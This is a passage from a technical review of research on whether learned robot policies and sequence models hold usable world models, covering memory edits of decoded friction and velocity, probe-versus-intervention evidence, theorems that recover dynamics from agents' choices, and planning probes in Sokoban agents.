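which is 0 if the edit does nothing and 1 if the policy acts exactly as it would in the other environment. If writing in a friction of 0.8 lowers the grip force from 20 N to 8 N, and the target is 6.25 N, the score is 0.87. An edit of the same size in a random direction should score close to zero. So should an edit to the mass estimate, and writing in the current value should change nothing at all.

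*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) applies an especially strict version of this test to a recurrent network that predicts the motion of two colliding discs. The network has a memory of 192 numbers and no policy. Liu and Chen collected 1,024 pairs of memory states that differed only because one disc's velocity had changed in one direction at the last step. From the differences, they found a small set of directions along which to edit the memory, and they fitted a linear map from a requested velocity change to the distance to move along each direction. They applied the edit once and let the network predict the next 12 steps without new observations. The edit passed if the predicted trajectory matched the one the simulator gives for the new velocity.

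The method needed at least four directions to work. With all settings fixed in advance, it passed on two of three newly trained networks. On the third, it failed only in cases without a collision, where 71% of the edits met every criterion, short of the required 80%. Random edits of equal size passed on none of the networks. The networks had trained on trajectories that included sudden velocity changes, so an ordinary policy's memory may be harder to edit.

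Edits to a disc's position also passed the basic trajectory test on all three networks used for development, but so did random edits and making no edit. Without these controls, it would have been easy to miss that the test was too lenient to detect the small shifts in position.

### Edits that fade

Liu and Chen's network received no observations after the edit, so nothing contradicted the new velocity. A policy, however, keeps receiving evidence about the true friction, so it will correct an edited estimate. In the earlier example with two friction values, suppose the object has high friction and the researcher inserts the memory of two slips, which raises the belief in low friction to 0.88. Each later nudge reduces the log-odds of low friction by about 0.58 on average, so after four or five nudges the belief in low friction is below 0.375 and the hand returns to the light grip. A researcher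 who only measured performance over whole episodes could miss the effect.

In an LSTM, an edit to the hidden state alone may fade even faster. The network computes a new hidden state from the cell state at every step, and the cell state still contains the old estimate. The edit should therefore change the cell state too.

One solution is to repeat the edit at every step. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a linear probe that reads a feature from a robot policy's activations, and a controller that adds a correction each time the network runs. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adjusts the strength of the correction based on how far the activations are from their target. It reports that edits without this feedback face a trade-off between steering the robot and completing the task.

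Holding an estimate in place creates another problem, because the policy keeps observing an object that behaves unlike its estimate, and in training such conflicts would have been brief. It is often better to edit the estimate once and measure the first few actions afterward, or to edit it while the observations contain no evidence about friction, such as when the hand is above the box.

An edit to the memory may also fade even if the policy receives no new evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, found that the memories of recurrent policies settle into stable cycles that suppress irrelevant variation. Small deviations from a stable cycle die out, so an edit that moves the memory off its cycle might disappear within a few steps even if the policy uses the parameter.

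Conversely, a probe may stop detecting an edit that still affects behaviour. In Liu and Chen's networks, almost all of the edit's effect had moved out of the four original directions after one step, yet it still shaped the predicted trajectory.

### Memory states the network would never produce

An edited memory may be unlike any the network has produced on its own. For example, the friction unit might encode a slippery object while other units encode that the object has never slipped. The policy's response to such a combination may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

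*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that three common editing methods all produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differ from each other, even where the edits changed the network's behaviour as intended. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited state is realistic. A researcher can measure how far each edited memory is from the nearest recorded one and discard edits that are much farther away than other real memories are. Swapped memories are safer because the network produced them, but they can still be out of place in their new environment.

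Robot policies can be very sensitive to small changes in their activations. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations in one layer of OpenVLA, an open-weight robot policy, with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few learned features. In layer 16, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance, but the policy's success rate fell from 68% to zero. The robot typically stopped moving, and because the scene then stayed the same, it did not start again.

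To avoid this, Jin and colleagues add only the difference that an edit makes to the reconstruction, so whatever the autoencoder fails to capture stays unchanged. The same precaution applies to any edit made through an imperfect model of the memory.

### Information stored in several places

An edit can also fail because the policy has another copy of the information. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, studied this in language models that infer a task, such as writing words in capitals or repeating them, from five examples in the prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, a simple probe on the last example token identified which of eight tasks the examples showed with 100% accuracy. Replacing the activations at that token with average activations from a different task, in each of the model's 28 layers, never made the model switch tasks. Zeroing that token's activations in a middle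 layer also changed nothing.

For the most favourable pair of tasks, replacing the layer 8 activations of all example tokens at once made the model switch from one task to the other in 96% of 50 tests. Across all 56 pairs, the average switch rate was 16.7% when the activations of the examples' answer tokens were replaced, and 40 pairs stayed below 10%.

Cheng and Zhang attribute the failure of single edits to redundancy, since the other examples still indicate the original task. Their conclusion that the edit transfers an output format more than an abstract task is also plausible, because capitalizing a word and capitalizing it with a full stop are nearly the same task, yet swapping between them never worked. The controls are less convincing than the paper's text suggests. Random activations and noise had no effect, but in the successful pair, activations with shuffled positions still caused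 a switch in 55% of tests.

A transformer policy's evidence about friction may be spread over fifty context tokens. Editing only the token from which it computes the action may then fail, because a later layer can read the friction from the other tokens again. To check, the researcher can probe later layers after the edit. If the probes still decode the old friction value, the network is getting it from another source, and the edit has to cover all the relevant tokens. If they decode the new value and the action still does not change, that is much better evidence than the failed edit alone that the policy does not use the estimate.

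### Feature edits in robot policies

Jin and colleagues looked for features that influence a robot's behaviour by measuring which ones changed at key moments, such as grasping. They then set one feature at a time to zero while the robot carried out simulated tasks. In OpenVLA, zeroing one of these features reduced the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. When they zeroed random features instead, the rate was 68.7%, so the drop did not come simply from zeroing a feature.

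In π0.5, a newer policy, zeroing a single feature in the part that processes images and instructions reduced success by at most 2.8 percentage points. In the part that generates the actions, zeroing almost any highly ranked feature reduced success from 96% to nearly zero, and even zeroing random features reduced it by up to 23 points. Such a collapse shows that the layer is sensitive but is weak evidence of what any feature represents. The features found in OpenVLA weren't specific either, since zeroing them reduced success about as much in other tasks as in those used to select them.

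Measuring movement gave more specific results. The researchers amplified one feature by half in each of two bowl-placing tasks. The robot lifted the bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task and 7.2 cm higher in the other, and every trial succeeded. This changed a particular aspect of behaviour in a controlled way, but one of the two features came from the random control group, so the method for choosing features does not explain the success.

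Edits can also change how a robot moves without changing its goal. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), steering a policy towards or away from a particular mug altered its path and pace, but it still went to the white mug that was its first subgoal. Researchers who counted any change in the trajectory as a success could wrongly conclude that the edit had changed the goal.

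In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), probes could identify the object named in the instruction almost perfectly, yet the policies did not reliably go to it. To see how instructions affect the actions, the paper replays recorded states and recomputes the action under different instructions, keeping the observations, the robot's state and the random noise the same. Policies that generate actions from random numbers need the same noise because otherwise two runs would differ even with the same instruction.

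### Probe scores as a guide to behaviour

The layer where a probe works best is often not the layer where edits have the most effect. *LEACE* reports that erasing part-of-speech information affected BERT mainly in layer 11, while linear probes for it do best in earlier layers. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a video generator. Physical information was easiest to decode at intermediate depth, but adding noise to earlier blocks of layers, and sometimes later ones, had the largest effect on the generated motion. Its explanation is that the network establishes the physical structure early and only later represents it in a form that a linear probe can read. Researchers who edit only the layer with the highest probe score may therefore miss the layer where edits have the most effect.

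Probe scores are also an imperfect way to choose between models. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (Bu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 ways of learning compact codes that represent the action between two video frames. It measured how well probes could recover the robot's physical actions from the codes, and how much the codes helped a model predict the next frame. Both measures correlated positively with the success of robots later trained with the codes, frame prediction more consistently, but neither was reliable enough to pick the best design.

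This comparison is somewhat unfair because the probes had only 50 training steps. They also decoded actions rather than a hidden property of the environment, so the result does not directly apply to friction or mass. Still, it suggests that a higher probe score is weak evidence that a policy will perform better.

### Physical parameters in adaptive policies

No published study appears to have edited a decoded friction, mass or size estimate in an adaptive policy and checked whether the actions changed to match. Researchers have made such edits to decoded plans in agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban, but the best-known evidence on physical parameters comes from weaker tests, such as the resets by Akkaya and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues watched their robot's estimate change on a slippery surface but did not edit it.

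Li and colleagues have stronger evidence that a policy uses its estimate, because their policy adapts only through its belief vector. Given doors that looked alike but opened differently, the policy opened 83% of them with one update step per adaptation and 97% with five. The vector clearly affects the policy's choices, but an update may change its estimates of several properties at once, so the comparison does not show that the policy uses any particular one.

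The closest experiment on a dynamics parameter used a sequence-prediction transformer that takes no actions. In *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026), the network receives the parameter of a simple equation along with 64 past states. The researchers changed the parameter, recorded the output of one attention layer and inserted it into a run with the original parameter. In some networks, replacing the second layer's output this way removed nearly all of the difference between the two runs' predictions. In another network that differed only in its random seed, it removed 59%. As a control, they inserted the layer's own output, which had no effect. Because the network received the parameter as an input, the experiment shows how information about the dynamics reaches the prediction but doesn't test whether a network uses a value it has inferred.

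OpenAI's cube-turning hand would be a good subject for the missing experiment, since cube size can be decoded from its memory and affects almost every grasp. A researcher could write a width of 64 mm into the memory while the hand holds a 52 mm cube, then compare the next finger commands with those the policy gives for a real 64 mm cube. The edit would have to be made just before the fingers open for a new grasp, because fingers already resting on the cube would reveal its true width.

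## Judging whether decoded beliefs amount to a world model

Writing a new friction value into a policy's memory might change the robot's actions in the right way, even if the policy contains no model of what its actions do.

### Four claims of increasing strength

Suppose a robot pushes a box, lets go, and earns a reward if the box stops on a target 0.4 m away. A box released at speed v slides a distance

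d = v² / (2μg),

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity, roughly 10 m/s². The correct release speed is 1.26 m/s if the friction is 0.2 and 1.79 m/s if it is 0.4. A policy could learn to convert its friction estimate directly into a release speed. If a researcher wrote 0.4 into its memory on a floor with friction 0.2, it would release the box at 1.79 m/s, and the box would slide 0.8 m. A policy with a model of sliding would do the same, but it could also use the edited value to predict that a box released at 1 m/s would stop after 0.125 m.

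A model of the dynamics needs the friction estimate as one of its inputs, but a policy can use the same estimate equally well to choose among learned reactions. The table lists four claims, from weakest to strongest, with the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Is a friction probe enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The memory correlates with friction | The probe beats the controls in new environments | Yes |
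| The memory holds an estimate that the policy can use | Editing the estimate changes the release speed to match | No |
| The network predicts what follows from the action it takes | Its predictions match the outcomes, and do better than assuming that the task succeeds | No |
| The network predicts what would follow from other actions | Its predictions match simulations of actions that the policy did not take | No |

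The evidence that OpenAI's robot hand stores cube size supports the claim that its memory correlates with cube size. A map decoded from an agent's memory contains more information about the consequences of actions, since the position of a wall determines which moves will fail. But the agent could also use the map to follow a familiar route without predicting anything.

A probe can correctly predict the results of the policy's own actions without using any physics. A competent policy nearly always puts the box on the target, so a probe that always answered "0.4 m" would nearly always be right. The researcher should therefore copy the simulator's state just before the release, try a range of speeds in the copies, and record where the box stops in each.

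A small nonlinear probe trained to decode these outcomes from the memory could learn the physics itself, because stopping distance follows from friction and speed by a short formula. A useful control is to train the same probe on only the speed and the decoded friction estimate. If the full memory state gives no better predictions, the probe may be calculating the distance rather than reading it from the memory. When the outcome depends on a single hidden parameter, the control will usually predict it just as well as the full memory state does, so the policy's behaviour on new goals is better evidence of a world model.

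### Strict and loose definitions

Whether a friction estimate counts as a world model also depends on the definition. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term has no precise definition, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". Zhu defines a world model broadly as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A friction estimate that guides a robot's grip would qualify.

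Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, also leave out the effects of actions. In their definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, maps its activations to a simplified description of the world. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- The world model is "learned" if no equally simple function of the network's input gives the same description. A probe on the raw history tests this.
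- It is "emergent" if no equally simple function of the network's output gives the description, since otherwise the task itself forces the network to represent it.
- It is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output, which interventions can test.

The first condition can be hard to meet because, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out, a long enough window of readings from a single sensor can already contain an equivalent of a system's full state. The condition on the output can exclude a belief because the policy uses it so directly. For example, the box-pushing robot's release speed depends only on its friction estimate, and squaring the speed and dividing by 8 recovers that estimate. If the researcher allows functions this simple, the estimate is not emergent.

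Stricter definitions require a world model to predict the effects of actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines one as an internal model that predicts how an environment evolves and how the agent's actions affect it, though not necessarily in every detail. *WoW* (2025), a paper on robots, similarly defines it as a learned function from the current state and action to the next state. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) discusses what separates a world model from a sophisticated image generator, and cites a benchmark in which faithful responses to actions predicted success on robot tasks far better than accurate pixels did. Under any of these definitions, decoding friction from a policy's memory is not enough to show that the policy has a world model.

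The strict and loose definitions differ in more than degree. A lookup table could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game. They also note that a network trained to simulate an environment doesn't necessarily contain a world model in their sense. A study should therefore define "world model" before reporting whether a policy has one.

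### Recovering the dynamics from an agent's choices

Suppose the box-pushing robot accepts any target distance and releases the box at the right speed for each. A researcher can then learn how far a box released at 1 m/s would slide by finding the target for which the robot chooses 1 m/s, which is 0.25 m if the coefficient of friction is 0.2. Repeating this for other speeds recovers the law of sliding from the robot's choices, whatever happens inside the network.

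Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a general result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model strictly, as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and chooses deterministically.

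The agent must also be competent at many goals. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is its depth. A goal can also offer a choice between several sequences. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

To estimate p, the probability that a leads from s to s′, Richens and colleagues pose a series of either-or goals:

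1. The agent can succeed by taking action a first, then returning to s and taking a in N separate trials, and landing in s′ at most k times.
2. It can also succeed by taking a different action b first, then carrying out the same N trials, and landing in s′ more than k times.
3. The agent's first action reveals which option it is pursuing. The researcher records it for each k from 0 to N.
4. When k is small, an agent that knows the odds chooses b. When k is large, it chooses a. The switch happens near the most typical number of successes, so dividing the switching point by N gives an estimate of p.

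Each trial contributes two sub-goals and the first action adds one, so the depth is 2N + 1. The error of the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If p = 0.5, the depth n is 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5 / 45) ≈ 0.11, but the actual error is only 0.02. Depth 51 means 25 trials. An agent with this failure rate has to choose b when k is 11, because more than 11 successes are nearly twice as likely as 11 or fewer. It has to choose a when k is 13, because 13 or fewer successes are nearly twice as likely as more than 13. Both choices are open to it only when k is 12, so the estimate is 12/25 or 13/25.

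Even a poor agent's behavior is informative. With δ = 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, yet the switch must still fall between 9 and 16, and the estimate between 0.36 and 0.64. For a rare event with p = 0.01, however, the bound is about 0.02, twice p itself, and the procedure would return an estimate of zero. An agent can therefore be competent at these goals without having learned about unlikely transitions.

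The result depends on goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action, its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

An experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee accurate results. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth the agents could handle.

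### Random choices and hidden states

Real policies often choose at random and see only part of the state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases. With N trials, goals of depth 2N + 1 and δ below one half, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L / (3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

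For the same example, with p = 0.5, 25 trials and δ = 0.1, this gives about 0.19, compared with 0.11 for a deterministic agent. The proof requires δ to be below one half because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet nothing could be learned from its choices.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. Nearly 17 million sequences of outcomes meet the goal of landing in s′ at most 12 times in 25 trials. In his version, the agent chooses between two sequences, such as r successes in a row or s failures in a row. An optimal agent switches from one to the other where p^r equals (1 − p)^s, which determines p.

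The same bound holds even when the agent can't see the state and its observations never change. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. After the first action, its best strategy is to move at random until the trials are over. Only the first action depends on what the agent knows, and a competent agent must have acquired that knowledge beforehand, for example during training. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent in such an environment would not need to know the dynamics. The result might also be false if the agent were penalized for taking a long time.

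### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem has little bearing on the robot controllers in this field. OpenAI's hand had to turn a cube to requested positions, and most walking robots only follow a commanded speed. Such a controller never receives a goal like "land in this state at most 12 times", so nobody can query it as the theorem requires, and its competence at one task does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of goals as the depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 20 states, 5 actions and depth 51, that is 102,000 goals.

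Hidden parameters are still a problem even with the extension to partial observability. Friction stays fixed during an episode, so no sequence of actions leads from a low-friction state to a high-friction one, which violates the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. If a researcher instead treats each friction value as a separate environment, the agent has to make its revealing first choice before it has any evidence about friction. To avoid this, the researcher could let an adaptive policy handle the object for a few seconds, save its memory, and pose all the either-or goals from that point. If the policy is competent at them in every environment, the theorem should apply to it in its adapted state, and the recovered probabilities should differ between slippery and rough objects. Richens and colleagues also describe a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt that is closer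 to domain randomization. Under that theorem, an agent that adapts to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it.

Even where the theorem applies, it does not show where the model is stored. The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it works on a network whose activations are inaccessible, but it doesn't identify anything to probe or edit. A huge table that listed the right first action for every goal would pass, just as a network that simulates the environment would. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses one, for example to plan.

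They argue that their procedure has an advantage over probing because it needs no training. With a trained probe, it is unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or both. They also argue that evidence from interventions risks circularity, because it requires the agent to respond sensibly to an edit, which already takes a causal model. This objection is weaker when the researcher measures the response instead of assuming it. Probing, however, can find knowledge in an agent that uses it badly.

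Letcher and colleagues recover dynamics from a different source, the agent's estimates of future reward for each action. Estimates for a single goal are often not enough. In a maze, they show whether an action brings the agent closer to the goal, but they don't distinguish between two cells at the same distance from it. Using several goals removes this ambiguity. Their method, P-learning, adjusts a candidate model of the environment until it agrees with the agent's estimates for every goal.

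They applied it to a simulated two-jointed arm that had learned to reach four positions with its fingertip. The agent's values were only roughly right, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal for new goals, including reaching a given joint velocity, although the agent had trained only on positions.

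The tiny model error is hard to interpret without a baseline, because an arm moves little in one time step and a model that predicted no movement might also do well. The success on new goals is stronger evidence. In another task, the models extracted from two agents trained on different kinds of goals were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues interpret this as a sign that both agents had similar knowledge, but errors from the extraction method would also be similar. As evidence against this alternative explanation, agents that earned more reward yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error across network sizes. The method doesn't yet cover partially observable environments, so it can't be applied directly to a policy that has to infer friction.

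### Good control with inaccurate dynamics

*General agents contain world models* might suggest that a successful agent must contain an accurate model of its environment's dynamics. *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, from October 2026, tests this on agents that have an explicit component for predicting the future. It calls this component faithful if different states have different representations, and if predicting forward from a representation gives the same result as letting the environment advance and encoding the new state. To test the second condition, the study has the model predict many steps ahead from a recorded sequence of actions, without new observations. It then computes the R² between the predicted representations and those from the real recording, a measure it calls latent rollout consistency.

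A demonstration with a cart that has to swing up a pole shows why probes can't replace this test. The planner used the true simulator as its model, and the researchers added noise to the simulated transitions. Probes for the state kept an R² of 1 because the noise did not affect the representation of the current state, but the reward fell along with the rollout consistency.

The study then trained three kinds of model. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn a model together with a controller for one task. LeWM learns only to predict its own representations, and a planner uses the trained model afterwards. The table shows results for the cart and pole when the input is either the state or a single image plus the true velocities. The velocity error is the error of a nonlinear probe, as a percentage of the error with shuffled targets.

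| Model and input | Velocity error | Consistency, 10 steps | Consistency, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, true state | 1.2% | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, image and velocities | 1.8% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 0.7% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, image and velocities | 1.3% | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

The probe error is below 2% in every row, but it does not predict rollout quality or reward. TD-MPC2 earned almost full reward even though its rollouts were nearly useless after 30 steps. The study suggests that TD-MPC2's training allowed task-specific shortcuts, or that its policy and value networks hold the predictive information instead. LeWM's predictions were accurate over 30 steps, but this was not enough to plan the whole swing, and LeWM has no learned controller to compensate.

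The study concludes that none of the models solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. This is too strong for models that received the true state, because LeWM then produced almost perfect rollouts and did well at the task. The test recordings also came from random actions, so the task-trained models' rollout scores may partly reflect states that their own controllers rarely visit. The results still show that an agent can represent the state accurately and control the system well while its explicit model predicts badly, so the common inference from those two abilities to a good explicit model is invalid.

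### Sequence models that predict well

Researchers have had a similar argument about networks that predict sequences. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests such models in environments with a finite set of states and fixed rules. Its tests draw on a classic theorem about formal languages, which says that two sequences lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. The models did well on existing tests in games, logic puzzles and navigation but much worse on the new ones. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes one of these models, which gave nearly perfect driving directions in New York City without having formed an accurate map of it. Such models can fail at tasks only slightly different from the original.

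Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that when a standard probe can predict several descriptions of the state from a network's activations, it can't show which one the network uses. They fine-tune the network on small datasets whose labels depend only on the true state, then examine how it generalizes. If the network relies on that state, it should give the same answer for two sequences that end in the same state, and often different answers for sequences that end in different states.

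Their main example was a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on simulated orbits in 10 million solar systems. It predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, but its predictions were poor. They searched for a formula that fitted these predictions and found a different, nonsensical law in each of five samples of solar systems. A model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

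Part of this test may be unfair because of a problem that also arises in estimating friction and mass. A light planet's orbit is nearly the same whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to its mass. The transformer therefore had little evidence about mass, while the comparison model received it directly. This doesn't explain the transformer's failure within a single solar system, where each planet's mass is constant and the predicted force should still vary correctly with distance.

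Tests on the board game Othello showed more clearly what the networks had learned instead. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to reconstruct the board from the moves, their boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks had kept the information they needed to predict a legal move, much as a policy might keep only enough about friction to choose between two grips.

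*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) responds to the result on orbits by attributing the transformer's failure to its built-in tendencies, or inductive biases. On this view, the failure comes from one architecture and training method and does not show that prediction can never lead to a model of the physics. Vafa and colleagues themselves cite a 2023 study in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravity.

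Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow that a network may have a partial world model and also rely on rough heuristics. Studies of Othello networks fit this view, since some found that editing the decoded board changes the predicted moves, while others found a patchwork of rules. A network could also store the state but not use it during fine-tuning, so a bad score on the test by Vafa and colleagues doesn't prove that the state is missing. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends their work by searching for sequences that make a model break the rules, and it warns that probes may wrongly indicate that an implicit world model is sound.

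The fine-tuning test would be easy to apply to the box-pushing policy. A researcher could fine-tune a copy of the network to predict the stopping distances of boxes released at 1 m/s on 20 floors with medium friction, then test it on very slippery and very rough floors. An untrained network would serve as the lower reference point, and a small model given the true friction as the upper one. If the fine-tuned policy predicted nearly as well as the small model on the unfamiliar floors, that would suggest its memory represents friction in a form that can be used for more than the reaction it learned in training.

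## Testing whether the policy plans

The robot that pushes a box towards a target 0.4 m away could turn its friction estimate into a release speed in two ways. It could look up a speed learned for that level of friction, or it could plan by predicting where the box would stop at a range of speeds and choosing the speed that brings it closest to the target.

Both kinds of robot adapt equally well and release the box at the same speed for any given friction estimate, so neither probing for friction nor editing the estimate would distinguish them.

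### Four tests for planning

One way to tell the robots apart is to combine familiar conditions in a new way. Suppose the friction is 0.2 for the first 0.3 m of floor and 0.4 after that, and the robot can see where the surface changes. Both robots have trained on both surfaces, but never on a floor that contains both. The correct release speed is

v = √(2 × 10 × (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1)) ≈ 1.41 m/s.

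A robot that looks up the speed for the floor under the box chooses 1.26 m/s, and the box stops 5 cm short. If it looks up the speed for the average of the two friction values, it chooses 1.55 m/s, and the box goes 5 cm too far. A robot that simulates the slide can stop the box at the target on the first try, if its model can handle a change of surface.

Researchers can also look for a plan inside the network, or check whether the network makes better decisions when it has more time to compute. Each test has a weakness:

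| Test | Result expected if the policy plans | How a policy that doesn't plan could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Decode future states or actions before they occur | The probe beats one that sees only the observations | Its behaviour is regular enough to predict from its current situation |
| Edit the decoded future | The agent carries out the edited plan, including steps that the researcher did not specify | The edit acts directly on the next action |
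| Allow extra computation before acting | Decisions improve, most of all on hard problems | A recurrent network may need several steps to settle on any answer |
| Combine familiar dynamics in a new way | The agent responds sensibly at the first attempt | A learned rule happens to work in the new case |

The best evidence comes from board games and puzzles in which the agent sees the whole board. It has no hidden friction or mass to infer, so these studies test for planning separately from belief.

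### Decoding and editing plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. The player can't pull, so one push can leave a box stuck against a wall and make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no component designed to predict the results of actions. Its network, a DRC, has three LSTM layers arranged like the board, each with 32 cell-state numbers per square. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a tick.

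Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them guide its actions. They looked for plans in the form of two concepts, each of which assigns a label to every square:

- Agent approach direction: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- Box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

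The possible labels are up, down, left, right and never. They depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode ended.

For each square, a linear probe predicted the label from that square's 32 numbers. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. They scored the probes by macro F1, which gives each of the five labels equal weight, because most squares have the label "never". Probes on the memory did far better than probes on the raw observation. A linear probe on a single square can't compute a route across the board, so the network must have computed it.

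The decoded labels formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the paths, often several at once, grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which searches from the start and the goal until the two searches meet. In some examples, the agent first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues take these revisions as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans, but these selected examples are the only direct evidence on that criterion.

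The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. The probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate over those ticks. The board did not change during this time, so the improvement came from computation alone. The agent also formed plans on boards unlike those in training, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appeared or disappeared.

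To test whether the plans guide the agent, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push the last box to its target by a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They edited the cell state by adding the probe's weight vector for "never" at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at one square at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors of similar size from random, untrained probes.

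| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often in the levels that tested the agent's own route. Their success rates had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across the five sets, so some random vectors must have worked well. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can drive the agent off it. The result for the box's route in layer 3 is more convincing, because random edits there almost never worked. The researchers marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest.

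They also examined checkpoints from the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could decode the two concepts, the more extra levels the agent solved when given five steps to think. This is weaker evidence than the edits, since two measures that both improve with training will correlate even if they are unrelated.

### How the Sokoban agent chooses a route

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied the same type of network on harder levels. They distinguish a plan, a sequence of future actions, from search, which generates several plans, evaluates them and selects the best. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When they edited the memory to change the direction of a box, the agent moved the box in the new direction in 49% of cases. The figure was 83% when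 they counted an edit as successful if the box could be redirected in any direction that did not get it stuck.

A probe for the agent's own direction had a fairly good F1 score of 72%, compared with 86% for box directions. But edits based on this probe worked in only 7% of cases, or 21% by the more generous count. How accurately a probe predicts the future from the memory is therefore a poor guide to whether the decoded information controls behaviour.

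Their evidence that the agent computes its moves instead of looking them up is stronger. Six extra thinking steps at the start raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%, and levels with longer solutions benefited more. Without those steps, the agent placed its first box about four steps too early in levels that it solved only with them. The agent also sometimes gives itself extra time by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Its plans were worse than usual when it began to circle (an F1 of 51%, compared with 68% at matching times in other episodes) and then improved faster than usual. Forcing it to wait for six steps first removed about 75% of the early circling.

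However, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigns a value to each plan and picks the highest-valued one. The benefit of thinking time also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search.

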